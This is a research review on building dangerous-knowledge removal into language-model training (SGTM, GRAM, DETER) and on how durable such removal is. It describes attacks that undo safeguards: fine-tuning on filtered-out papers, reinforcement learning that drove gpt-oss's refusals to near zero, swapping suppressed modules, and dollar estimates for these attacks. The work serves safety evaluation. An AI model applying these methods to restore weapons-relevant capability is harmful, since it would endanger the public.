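Filtering happens before training, and a model can learn from every document the filter misses. Unlearning starts after training, when the knowledge has already spread through the weights, and mostly hides it instead of removing it. These weaknesses are hard to fix before or after training, so some researchers want to change the training run itself.

Researchers have tried two ways of building removal into the training run. Localization lets the model learn the forget domain but confines that knowledge to a small set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. Suppression removes forget-domain documents from the ordinary training data and trains the model to predict some of them badly.

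### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

*Beyond Data Filtering*, published by Shilov and colleagues in December 2025, describes selective gradient masking (SGTM), a form of localization that improves on gradient routing, a technique from 2024. Before training, the developer reserves part of every layer for the forget domain. In a first test, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In each layer, they reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 2,048 neurons that process each token separately.

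SGTM then treats text differently depending on its label. For a story labeled as Spanish, the model uses all its weights to predict the words, and the training program computes the gradients, which determine how each weight should change. The program then sets the gradients of the general weights to zero, so only the reserved weights learn from the story. For text confidently labeled as English, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the general weights learn to work without them. Text without a confident label trains all the weights as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

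When the labeling misses a Spanish story, SGTM mostly doesn't fail the way a filter does, because of an effect called absorption. The missed story can still update the general weights. But once the model has learned Spanish in the reserved weights from the labeled stories, it tends to use those weights for any Spanish text, so a missed story mostly updates them too. Shilov and colleagues checked this by turning off all the masking in a trained model and measuring which weights each language would change. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text changed the reserved ones more than the general ones.

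They also measured how much Spanish gets through. Let $n$ be the number of Spanish tokens without a label, and $n_0$ the number of Spanish tokens that would bring an ordinary model to the same loss on Spanish. The leakage is $n_0/n$, which is 1 for a filter by definition. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the leakage was

$$\frac{n_0}{n} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007.$$

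The model had seen 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens and learned about as much from them as an ordinary model learns from one million. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging because text missed by a filter probably does more damage in larger models. But these models are tiny, and Spanish is easier to separate from English than dangerous virology is from harmless virology, since the two kinds of virology share most of their vocabulary.

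### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a second, harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and made biology the forget domain, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. For each model, the table shows how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, as a percentage of the full run.

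| Method | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry and earth science (%) | Other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5 | 93 | 110 |
| Strict filter | 4 | 33 | 115 |
| SGTM | 1 | 62 | 95 |

SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and did much less harm to the related sciences. It made training on other subjects slightly less efficient, while the filtered models improved on those subjects because they used the freed training time for other articles. The 1% is less certain than the other figures because it comes from a curve fitted to four unfiltered models, the smallest of which already used almost 2% of the compute. SGTM also did better than both filters when the team repeated the experiment with military history and warfare as the forget domain.

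SGTM resisted fine-tuning no better than strict filtering did. The attack trained each model on equal parts biology and other text until its biology loss matched the unfiltered model's. This took 13 million biology tokens for a model that had learned biology before undergoing the unlearning method RMU, 85 million for the weakly filtered model, and 92 million for both the strictly filtered model and the SGTM model.

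The researchers also checked whether SGTM held up only because its model was slightly weaker overall. They attacked filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all the models started with about the same loss on general subjects. SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first, and then the two fell together. The researchers interpret the early drop as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

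Localization is meant to reproduce a model that never saw the forget domain, so at best it can match a perfect filter. It helps when the labels are poor, but it gives no reason to expect more tamper resistance than good filtering provides.

### One training run, several models

Another advantage of localization over filtering is that it gives the developer two models. The developer could give approved virologists the version from before deletion and everyone else the version from after it.

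Letting a subject use the general weights more freely helps the model learn it but reduces how much of it the developer can delete. With SGTM's strictest masking, the full version was poor at biology, the subject it was supposed to keep. Before deletion, its biology loss only matched that of an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute. Looser masking raised this to 70%, but after deletion that version still matched an unfiltered model trained with 12% of the compute, which was more biology than either filter left behind.

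Roland and colleagues tried to get both versions right with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The filtered models that they trained at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters served as the standard for GRAM to match. GRAM adds small modules to every layer instead of reserving existing neurons. If $h$ is the input to a layer's neurons, the output is

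$$E_0(h) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} m_i\,E_i(h),$$

where $E_0$ is the core, which is always on, $E_1$ to $E_4$ are modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and each $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 16 possible models.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the shared core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, but in the main experiment it updated the core on only about half of the virology batches. This keeps most of the virology in the module while letting the module build on general knowledge. On ordinary text, training always updates the core, and a randomly chosen module is also on in a fifth of the batches so that the core learns to work with or without one.

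At 800 million parameters, GRAM matched separately filtered models on subjects that were switched on and on those switched off. It also resisted the team's small fine-tuning attack about as well as the filtered models did. Training five filtered models took five times as much compute as training GRAM. GRAM stayed close to filtering at all seven sizes, though its result at 5 billion parameters on virology, the subject it was meant to keep, was an outlier that the team attributes to its choice of settings.

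GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are missing. In the test with half the labels missing, GRAM performed on the removed subjects like an unfiltered model after 60% of its training, while the filtered model performed like one after 85%. That is a large improvement, but a model with 60% of the training still has much of the capability, so absorption can't replace decent labeling.

A simpler method performed about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. The developer trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and trains a small LoRA adapter for each subject on the removed documents. This is close to Kyle O'Brien's proposal to make a second version of a filtered model for registered biologists. Roland and colleagues note that they used only a small amount of specialist text, which favors adapters. The adapters did worse when the team switched on several at once, and they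 had no protection against missing labels. A developer with good labels who needs one subject at a time therefore has little reason yet to use GRAM's more complicated training run.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or GRAM to separate. A developer who keeps the modules has to protect them, because anyone who steals the complete weights gets the virology module too. Someone who steals a filtered model would still have to find the missing papers and train on them.

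*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) localizes knowledge to single documents. In each layer of its one-billion-parameter model, 500 neurons are active on all text. Each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles also activates its own random set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. Facts that appear in only one article collect mostly in that article's set, and switching the set off removes them, while facts that several articles share survive. This suits a publisher's takedown request. But a dangerous fact repeated in many papers would also survive, so a developer would have to treat the whole subject as one source. Ghosal and colleagues did this with the Harry Potter books, and the removal withstood a relearning attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

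### Training against the removed documents

Localization confines dangerous knowledge to a designated part of the model. DETER, a suppression method that Glarou and Jaggi propose, instead tries to make the knowledge harder to learn. They point out that filtering gives a model no explicit signal about how to behave on the removed subject, and that the removed documents could be used to provide one.

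A classifier first ranks the documents by medical content, and the developer removes the highest-ranked ones until they make up 20% of the corpus. The most clearly medical of these, equal to 5% of the corpus, become the negative examples. Ordinary training then runs on the remaining 80%. After every 50 ordinary steps, the program takes one step in the opposite direction on a batch $B$ of negative examples. With a plain optimizer, this step would be

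$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L(\theta; B),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ is the loss on the batch, $\eta$ is the learning rate for ordinary training and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The extra steps add about 2% to the compute.

Optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi keep separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps. When they used the same averages for both, the medical loss at the end of training was much higher, which made the suppression look stronger. But nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of an attack, and the models had also become very bad at biology. A high loss before an attack is therefore a poor guide to how long a safeguard will last.

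They attacked DETER with the same fine-tuning on PubMed papers that they used on the filtered models. The table shows how many million tokens it took to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Parameters (millions) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1× |
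| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1× |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5× |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4× |

The number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as models grew, while the number needed to undo DETER rose more than fivefold. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and used weaker suppression at the largest size, so the exact trend is uncertain, but the twentyfold gap between the two methods is too large to be due to chance. The RMU column shows RMU added to filtering, so it doesn't compare RMU with filtering.

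In the most informative comparison, the researchers pretrained a 521-million-parameter model on filtered data, then applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents. Undoing this took only 6% more tokens than undoing the filter alone, whereas undoing DETER took 13.5 times as many. Nearly the same operation is therefore much harder to undo when applied during training than at the end. The researchers suggest that ordinary training keeps supporting useful predictions on other subjects while the suppression steps oppose medical ones, but they have not tested this.

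The method moderately reduced performance in neighboring subjects. At the largest model size, it raised the loss on correct answers to biology exam questions by 0.59 compared with the unfiltered model, while document filtering raised it by 0.44 and token filtering by 1.01.

### Hidden or never learned

DETER's starting point is strange for a model that simply lacks medical knowledge. At 1,030 million parameters, document filtering raised the loss on PubMed papers by 0.21, and DETER raised it by 8.04. Since loss is an average of logarithms, the filtered model typically gave the correct next token about four fifths of the probability that the unfiltered model did:

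$$e^{-0.21} \approx 0.81, \qquad e^{-8.04} \approx \frac{1}{3{,}100}.$$

The DETER model gave it a probability of about 1 in 3,100. A lack of knowledge can't explain a gap that large, so the model must have learned to avoid the words a medical text would contain.

During the fine-tuning attacks, the DETER model's loss fell gradually and stayed above the filtered model's loss throughout. If this avoidance were only superficial, the loss should have dropped to the filtered model's level within a few steps, as it did with RMU. This is good evidence that DETER's effect is more durable than RMU's, but weaker evidence that DETER leaves the model with less medical knowledge than filtering does.

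Medical exam questions are a better test of knowledge than loss on papers. At 521 million parameters, the document-filtered model's loss on correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before the attack, and 1.54 above it when the two models had the same loss on PubMed papers. The attack had taught the filtered model to predict medical papers without making it any better at medical questions. The token counts in the table therefore mostly reflect how much text it takes to learn the style of such papers, and a safety case shouldn't treat them as the amount needed to restore medical knowledge.

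Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest model to about 16 million tokens. On medical questions, DETER kept its advantage over document filtering but ended level with token filtering, which involves no suppression. It also ended level with token filtering at 521 million parameters. So its ninefold advantage over token filtering on PubMed papers did not hold on medical questions once the attacker had used more text. The two methods could work together, since one removes medical sentences that the other leaves in, but nobody has yet reported training a model with both.

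Suppression without filtering made the smallest models harder to fine-tune, but it would carry a greater risk of only hiding knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi warn that a larger model might have enough capacity to learn medicine from its ordinary training text and also learn not to show it. Removing most medical documents first leaves much less knowledge to hide, and an attacker who removes the suppression is still left with a filtered model.

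Two existing tests would help show whether DETER hides medical knowledge or prevents the model from learning it. In the first, the attacker would fine-tune a DETER model on unrelated text, which was enough to undo RMU. If medical loss fell sharply, the suppression would be easy to remove, and any medical ability beyond the filtered model's would have been present before the fine-tuning. The second, Deeb and Roger's split test, would show whether relearning some medical facts brings back others that the attacker never supplied. The published attacks on DETER used only medical papers.

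### Attackers who know the method

Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that undid each safeguard fastest, which makes their attack stronger than one with fixed settings. They cite Qi and colleagues, who found that better fine-tuning settings could greatly reduce the durability reported for earlier defenses. But Glarou and Jaggi's attack still uses ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who knew how DETER worked might first train the model on a mixture of general and medical text to restore normal predictions, or replace the layers that suppression had changed most. Against SGTM or GRAM, an attacker could put a new module where the old one had been and train only that module. These attacks may not work, but a developer who publishes the weights has to assume that people will try them.

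Attackers could also paste the missing papers into the prompt without changing the weights. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

The subjects tested are also less dangerous than the ones that motivate the work. GRAM came closest, with real papers on virology and cybersecurity, but Roland and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted such papers. SGTM's models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, the proxy benchmark for weapons knowledge. The researchers tested base models, and Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether training a model to follow instructions would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

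A training run at the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models, 6.9 billion parameters, would fill several of these gaps at once. At that size, WMDP-Bio could distinguish filtered models from unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues have also already published a fine-tuning attack that uses 305 million tokens, about 150 times as many as it took to undo DETER.

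## What it costs to undo each kind of removal

O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered language models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. Maiwald and colleagues, who ran the protein experiments, write that undoing filtering with the same attack would cost less than 100 dollars. These findings are compatible because 300 million tokens is a lot of specialist text but takes very little computing to train on.

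O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack four times, which took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. From this, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run updating all the weights takes close to 10 chip-hours, or 50 dollars at 5 dollars an hour. A separate calculation gives nearly the same answer. At about 6 operations per parameter and token, the attack takes

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP},$$

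or 13 exaFLOP. Maiwald and colleagues assume for their own experiments that an H100 chip performs about 1.2 exaFLOP an hour. At that speed the attack takes between 10 and 11 hours.

However, the 50-dollar attack may not have fully restored the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues treat the 305 million tokens as the most that recovery takes, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were still worse than the baseline when the attack ended, so full recovery might take more text. Even an attack ten times as long would cost only about 500 dollars in computing.

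An attacker has other expenses too. The total is roughly

$$K = k\,p\,\frac{6ND}{E} + K_{\text{data}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning tokens, $E$ is the number of operations a chip performs in an hour, and $p$ is the price of that hour. The attacker may need $k$ runs to find settings that work, and $K_{\text{data}}$ is the cost of collecting the right text, including the expertise to choose it. The 50-dollar estimate sets $k$ to 1 and $K_{\text{data}}$ to zero. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable dataset may not be available and that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. Twenty runs would still cost only about 1,000 dollars, so the dispute is mostly about $K_{\text{data}}$.

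### Why the published figures don't form a ranking

Researchers report recovery in different units. Counts of training steps are the least comparable, because a step can contain any number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 32,768 tokens per step in their attack on language models, and Maiwald and colleagues used 262,144 in the protein attack. Although the protein attack had half as many steps, it used more than four times as many tokens.

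The table compares four attacks. The 6.9-billion-parameter model is from O'Brien and colleagues, and the protein model is from Maiwald and colleagues. The other two are from Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with document filtering and DETER. A dagger marks figures calculated from the published numbers.

| Model | Attack tokens | Pretraining tokens | Share of pretraining | Compute (exaFLOP) | Computing cost (US dollars) | When the count stopped |
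|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered language model, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.055%† | 13† | about 50 | End of the planned attack |
| Filtered language model, 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 20.6 billion† | 0.0005%† | 0.0006† | under 0.01† | Equal loss on medical papers |
| DETER language model, 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 20.6 billion† | 0.010% | 0.013† | about 0.04† | Equal loss on medical papers |
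| Filtered protein model, 3 billion | 0.8–1.3 billion† | 315 billion | 0.25–0.42%† | 14–24 | 47–79 | Equal loss on viral proteins |

Measured by the share of pretraining needed to undo it, filtering looks at least 500 times as durable in the protein model as in Glarou and Jaggi's language model. But that share depends partly on how long the developer trained the model, which has nothing to do with the safeguard. Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 tokens per parameter, O'Brien and colleagues about 80, and Maiwald and colleagues about 105. The attacks on the protein model and the 6.9-billion-parameter model cost similar amounts, yet their shares differ by a factor of four to eight. The tokens also differ, since a protein token is one amino acid and a text token is a word or part of one.

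The studies also used different stopping points. O'Brien and colleagues tracked benchmark scores and stopped after two passes over their text, while the other two teams stopped once the filtered model's loss matched an unfiltered model's. The experiments on the genome model Evo 2 had no unfiltered version for comparison, so they could show only partial recovery.

Studies that measure recovery by loss can still get very different results. Shilov and colleagues removed biology articles from the training data of a 254-million-parameter model, and restoring its loss on biology took 85 million biology tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model, with 224 million parameters, needed only 0.12 million medical tokens, about 700 times fewer, although both teams had filtered whole documents. The most likely reason for most of the gap is that Glarou and Jaggi's model could lower its loss quickly by learning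 the style of scientific papers, whereas Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia throughout, so their model had only the content to learn.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on defenses against malicious fine-tuning, counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability, because a model that has lost its fluency is of little use to the attacker. None of the stopping points in the table requires the model to keep its general ability. Adding that requirement would probably make little difference for the protein models. At 650 million parameters, recovery closed a gap of about 0.4 in viral loss and raised the loss on other proteins by less than 0.03.

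Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, because every model faces the same attack and stopping point. In these comparisons, unlearning after training is consistently the easiest to undo, followed by document filtering and then token filtering. DETER was at least as hard to undo as token filtering. But undoing any of them takes little computation at the model sizes tested.

### Whether data is the real barrier

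O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to find good data harder to get than compute. Because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, they infer that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert input. They think truly hazardous data would be even harder to assemble. They say the relationship between the effort spent on such a dataset and the success of training on it is not well understood.

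The WMDP budget is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay, because it covered thousands of test questions developed by experts, and an attacker doesn't need those. The papers used in the attack were already public, so Li and colleagues had to select them but not write them.

A more general objection to the data argument is that an attacker seems able to find anything a filter removes, because a filter can remove only text that the developer has collected, most of it from the public web. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they removed, but the originals are still online. Filtering makes no difference to results that a laboratory kept secret, since they were never in the training data.

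The attacker also has to know which documents matter. An unfiltered model has already been trained on thousands of relevant papers and can answer questions about them in plain language. Someone with a filtered model has to work out what is missing, find it among hundreds of millions of documents, and judge whether the retrained model's answers are correct. A virologist could probably do this, but a person with only a basic scientific education, the kind of attacker that Anthropic's thresholds describe, probably could not. Wallace and colleagues, who collected biology data at OpenAI, note that assembling some of it likely took more expertise than a novice would have.

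The main obstacle to collecting the data is therefore expertise, and how much an attacker needs depends on the subject. For proteins there is hardly any obstacle, because public databases label sequences by organism. Maiwald and colleagues also found that an attacker doesn't need the complete collection. When they left all retroviruses out of the fine-tuning data, performance on the other viruses still recovered with about the same compute.

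AI can cheaply produce many practice problems, which could make removals easier to undo. In OpenAI's tests, though, this data had modest results and wasn't enough to teach the hardest skills. Wallace and colleagues used the company's o3 model to plant the errors in gpt-oss's practice protocols, but this training did not bring gpt-oss up to expert level. They also trained it on solutions that a precursor of o3 had found to hacking challenges, but its results did not improve.

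AI-written text is a more serious concern as a source of missing facts, if the model writing it has those facts and will output them. An attacker with unrestricted access to such a model could use it directly and would not need the filtered one. A guarded model is a harder case, and *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) argues that even its harmless-looking answers can help make an open model more capable in dangerous areas.

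### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate what an attacker could do with it. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, access to specialist data and a budget of millions of dollars for computing time. That budget is at least 20,000 times the estimated price of the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' model.

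They also assumed that the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. An attacker is more likely to lack the expertise for this than the money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours. At Maiwald and colleagues' price of 4 dollars an hour, that comes to 8.4 million dollars, which an attacker with a budget in the millions might be able to afford.

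The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a difficult science exam. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and trained it on a mixture of public question sets (including WMDP's biology and chemistry questions), OpenAI's own biology data and the protocols with planted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a browser and a terminal that had security-testing software.

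The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. It still scored lower than o3 on every internal test but one, where it led by one point. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold. On four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average.

Wallace and colleagues also compared it with other open-weight models of the time:

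| Biology test | Result of the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1-0528 or Qwen3 Thinking |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Clearly better than all three, as was gpt-oss before fine-tuning |
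| SecureBio's tests, on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

The team did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. This supports their conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little biological risk.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it got hints. The fine-tuned model made no attempt to use its browser 74% of the time, and browsing found something helpful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses that more facts about hacking would probably not have fixed, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

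OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the tests that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. The tests were reasonable evidence for releasing the model in 2025, but they show little about how durable its data filter is. The team worked around the filter and never trained the model on the documents it had removed, so the effort needed to undo it is still unknown. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training on those documents might add more capability than reinforcement learning did.

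Compute is unlikely to be the main part of that cost. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. By the formula above, training it on 305 million tokens would take about a quarter less compute than training O'Brien and colleagues' model, though the attacker would need chips with more memory in total.

### Which attackers filtering stops

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Filtering works best against people who use a downloaded model without modifying it. The model usually can't give them a removed fact, however cleverly they word the prompt. Filtering also prevents harmless fine-tuning from accidentally restoring the removed knowledge. Neither protection helps much if the user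 connects the model to a search engine that can find the filtered-out papers.

A determined attacker who lacks one of the necessary skills faces a delay. A programmer with no training in biology can easily pay for the fine-tuning but may choose the wrong papers and not notice when the model's answers are wrong. A biologist can choose the papers but may not know how to train a model, though AI coding agents are making that less of an obstacle. The length of the delay is unknown, but researchers could measure it safely by using a model that lacks knowledge of a harmless subject. They would give people with different backgrounds a fixed budget and time how long they take to get the model to a set score on a test of that subject.

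Filtering does little against a state or a well-funded group with its own specialists. They can choose the data, pay for many failed runs, and perhaps add their own unpublished results. Anyone able to steal a closed model's weights probably has similar resources.

Filtering one model also doesn't affect attackers who can switch to an unfiltered one. Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, scored far higher on WMDP-Bio than even the unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues, so an attacker would have no reason to restore the missing knowledge to their filtered one. Filtering makes an attacker's work harder only if the filtered model is better in some other way that matters, or if the developers of comparable models filter theirs too.

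Only one person has to do the work of restoring a removed ability. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, with the refusals trained out. A restored version of a filtered model could spread in the same way, and a novice could then use it without the data or skill needed to train it. The person who publishes it may mean no harm, since a virologist has good reasons to fine-tune a model on virology papers and share the result.

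## Whether inability carries over from one model generation to the next

Fine-tuning can end an inability in one set of weights, but a successor usually doesn't inherit the inability at all, because its developer pretrains it from random weights on a new collection of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure form under the EU's AI Act, states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise lists no earlier model on which Opus 5 depends. If either developer wanted its new model to lack knowledge that an older one had lacked, it had to keep that knowledge out again.

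### What a developer can reuse

A developer can keep the filter, the labeled examples used to build it and the tests that show whether it worked for the next model. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Reusing a finished data filter takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues ran both stages of theirs over all their text using about 0.25% of the compute needed to train one model.

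A filter covers a subject as it stood when the filter was built. O'Brien and colleagues extracted their blocklist from 15,231 papers, so it won't include a technique that researchers name next year. The classifier can't make up for that, because it reviews only the documents that the blocklist flags. Most papers about the new technique would still contain two older terms, which is enough to trigger the filter, but a short forum post might not.

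Anthropic's Opus models show that a weakness in one model can disappear in the next within months. Opus 5, from July 2026, was less capable at cyber offense and biological threats than its general ability would suggest, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training, thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5*. Two months later, Opus 5.5 was at least as good as Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's cyber tests. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic avoided the same training for Opus 5.5, so the improvement may come from different data, greater general ability or both.

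A developer can also make a successor by training the old weights further. The successor starts with the same gaps, but any later batch of training text can fill them.

### How removed knowledge can return

The most obvious way for a removed subject to return in the next model is through new web text. OpenAI collected web pages for Astra until about May 2026, and it lists academic, research and patent repositories among the most relevant sources. Between one model and the next, researchers publish new papers on a removed subject, and other people explain the old papers in blog posts, lecture notes and translations. GPT-2 learned crude French from small amounts of French text that a language filter had missed, which shows that a model can pick up a subject from what a filter lets through. No one appears to have measured whether a fixed filter misses a larger share of newer web text. A developer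 could find out by running one filter on web pages from different years and asking specialists to check samples of what it let through.

Some of the new text comes from AI models, and developers also generate such text deliberately. To generate text for training Astra, OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with specialized models of its own and from other companies. It used the specialized models partly to add text in domains where training data is scarce. Filtering a subject makes data on it scarce, so a program that looks for thinly covered subjects and adds text about them could undo the filter unless the developer excludes the filtered subject.

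Training text from a model with the same gap is much safer than text from an unfiltered one. Siddiqui and colleagues note that developers usually steer synthetic data with seed inputs drawn from real data. A developer could filter the seeds, but an unfiltered model can add facts when it expands them. No published experiment seems to test whether ordinary AI-written science text restores knowledge of a filtered subject. In the closest evidence, even deliberately false AI-written papers often raised the biology scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, though probably by helping the models guess.

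Distillation could transfer knowledge more efficiently than training on text the teacher writes, because the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which hold more information. Lee and colleagues' experiments with English and Korean showed that a student can inherit gaps in its teacher's knowledge. A teacher fluent in Korean would presumably have passed on the language through the same documents. If a developer filters the distillation documents but not the teacher's training data, the student might still learn some virology from the teacher's predictions on harmless biology text, though nobody appears to have tested this.

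Later training stages can also reintroduce knowledge that was filtered out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tried all four combinations of their strong and weak filters in pretraining and annealing. On the robust subset of WMDP-Bio, the four models scored within three points of one another, so it mattered little which stage had the looser filter. They did not test filtered pretraining followed by unfiltered annealing, which would show what happens when a developer fails to filter the later stage.

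The amount of text suggests the effect could be large. If the documents that the strong filter removed from the annealing set were of average length, keeping them would have added about 4.7 billion tokens, roughly 15 times as many as the team's main fine-tuning attack used. Much of that text was harmless, so the comparison overstates the danger. The team released its models from just before annealing, so another group could run the missing test with about a tenth of the original training compute.

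Post-training adds more data sources. OpenAI had experienced professionals create examples of real work for Astra, and it may train on people's conversations with ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. If a virologist pastes a filtered-out paper into a chat, the paper could end up back in the training data. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that developers can filter the data at every stage, including post-training.

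Reinforcement learning with tools teaches a model to look things up, and it may also leave some of what the model reads in the weights. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to browse the web partly so that it could find information from after June 2024, when its training data ends. Wallace and colleagues raised its biology scores by training it further with a browser, but browsing was only one part of that training and may account for only part of the gain. Finding out whether knowledge had moved into the weights would require testing a filtered model without its browser before and after such training. No published study seems to have done this.

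### The pressure to filter less

Developers filter web text mainly for quality, and larger training runs work better with looser quality filters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces BETR, a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. With $10^{20}$ FLOP of compute, models did best when trained on the top 3% of the text. With $10^{23}$ FLOP, the best share was 30%. The main experiments stopped at $10^{22}$ FLOP, so the second figure may rely on extrapolation.

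Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, go further, arguing that with enough compute, it is best not to filter for quality at all. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample, often repeating the text many times. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters, when trained for long enough, did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions.

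The team repeated the comparison against one common filter, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens. They project from the results that training on an archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat that filter at about $10^{30}$ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. Developers therefore have good reason to keep filtering for quality for some time.

Neither study removed text for safety. A quality filter discards repetitive or badly written pages, but a large model may still learn something useful from them. Safety filtering removes even good text because of what the model would learn from it, so learning more from the extra text is a failure in the forget domain. A developer could therefore drop every quality filter and still remove papers on dangerous virology.

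Looser quality filters would make that job harder, though. One filter that Mohri and colleagues tested keeps only English pages, which make up 28% of the tokens. Dropping it would more than triple the amount of text and add many languages, in which an English blocklist would catch very little.

Larger models may also learn more from whatever the safety filter leaves behind. Mohri and colleagues added documents with the words in random order to the training data, and sufficiently large models improved on text in normal order. They suggest that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still links "France" with "Paris". Fragments of a removed subject might help a large model in the same way, but Mohri and colleagues didn't test this.

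Selecting text by its similarity to benchmarks could conflict with safety more directly. One of BETR's target benchmarks is MMLU, which includes questions on virology and college biology. A developer using BETR may therefore favor some of the science that a safety filter would remove. Developers also have a strong reason to use BETR, since it matched a leading quality filter with about half the compute.

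### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely check which of these routes a developer has closed. OpenAI describes the text it used for Astra as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". The EU form also mentions keyword rules, classifiers and the matching of known files, but as ways to remove illegal content. OpenAI doesn't name any hazardous subject it filtered out or say what share of the text it removed. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives reducing personal information as the only purpose of filtering.

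OpenAI was more specific in its 2025 card for gpt-oss, where it named hazardous biosecurity knowledge as a target of its filter. Because the wording for Astra is vaguer, nobody outside the company could use the published documents to support an inability argument, though the change doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped filtering.

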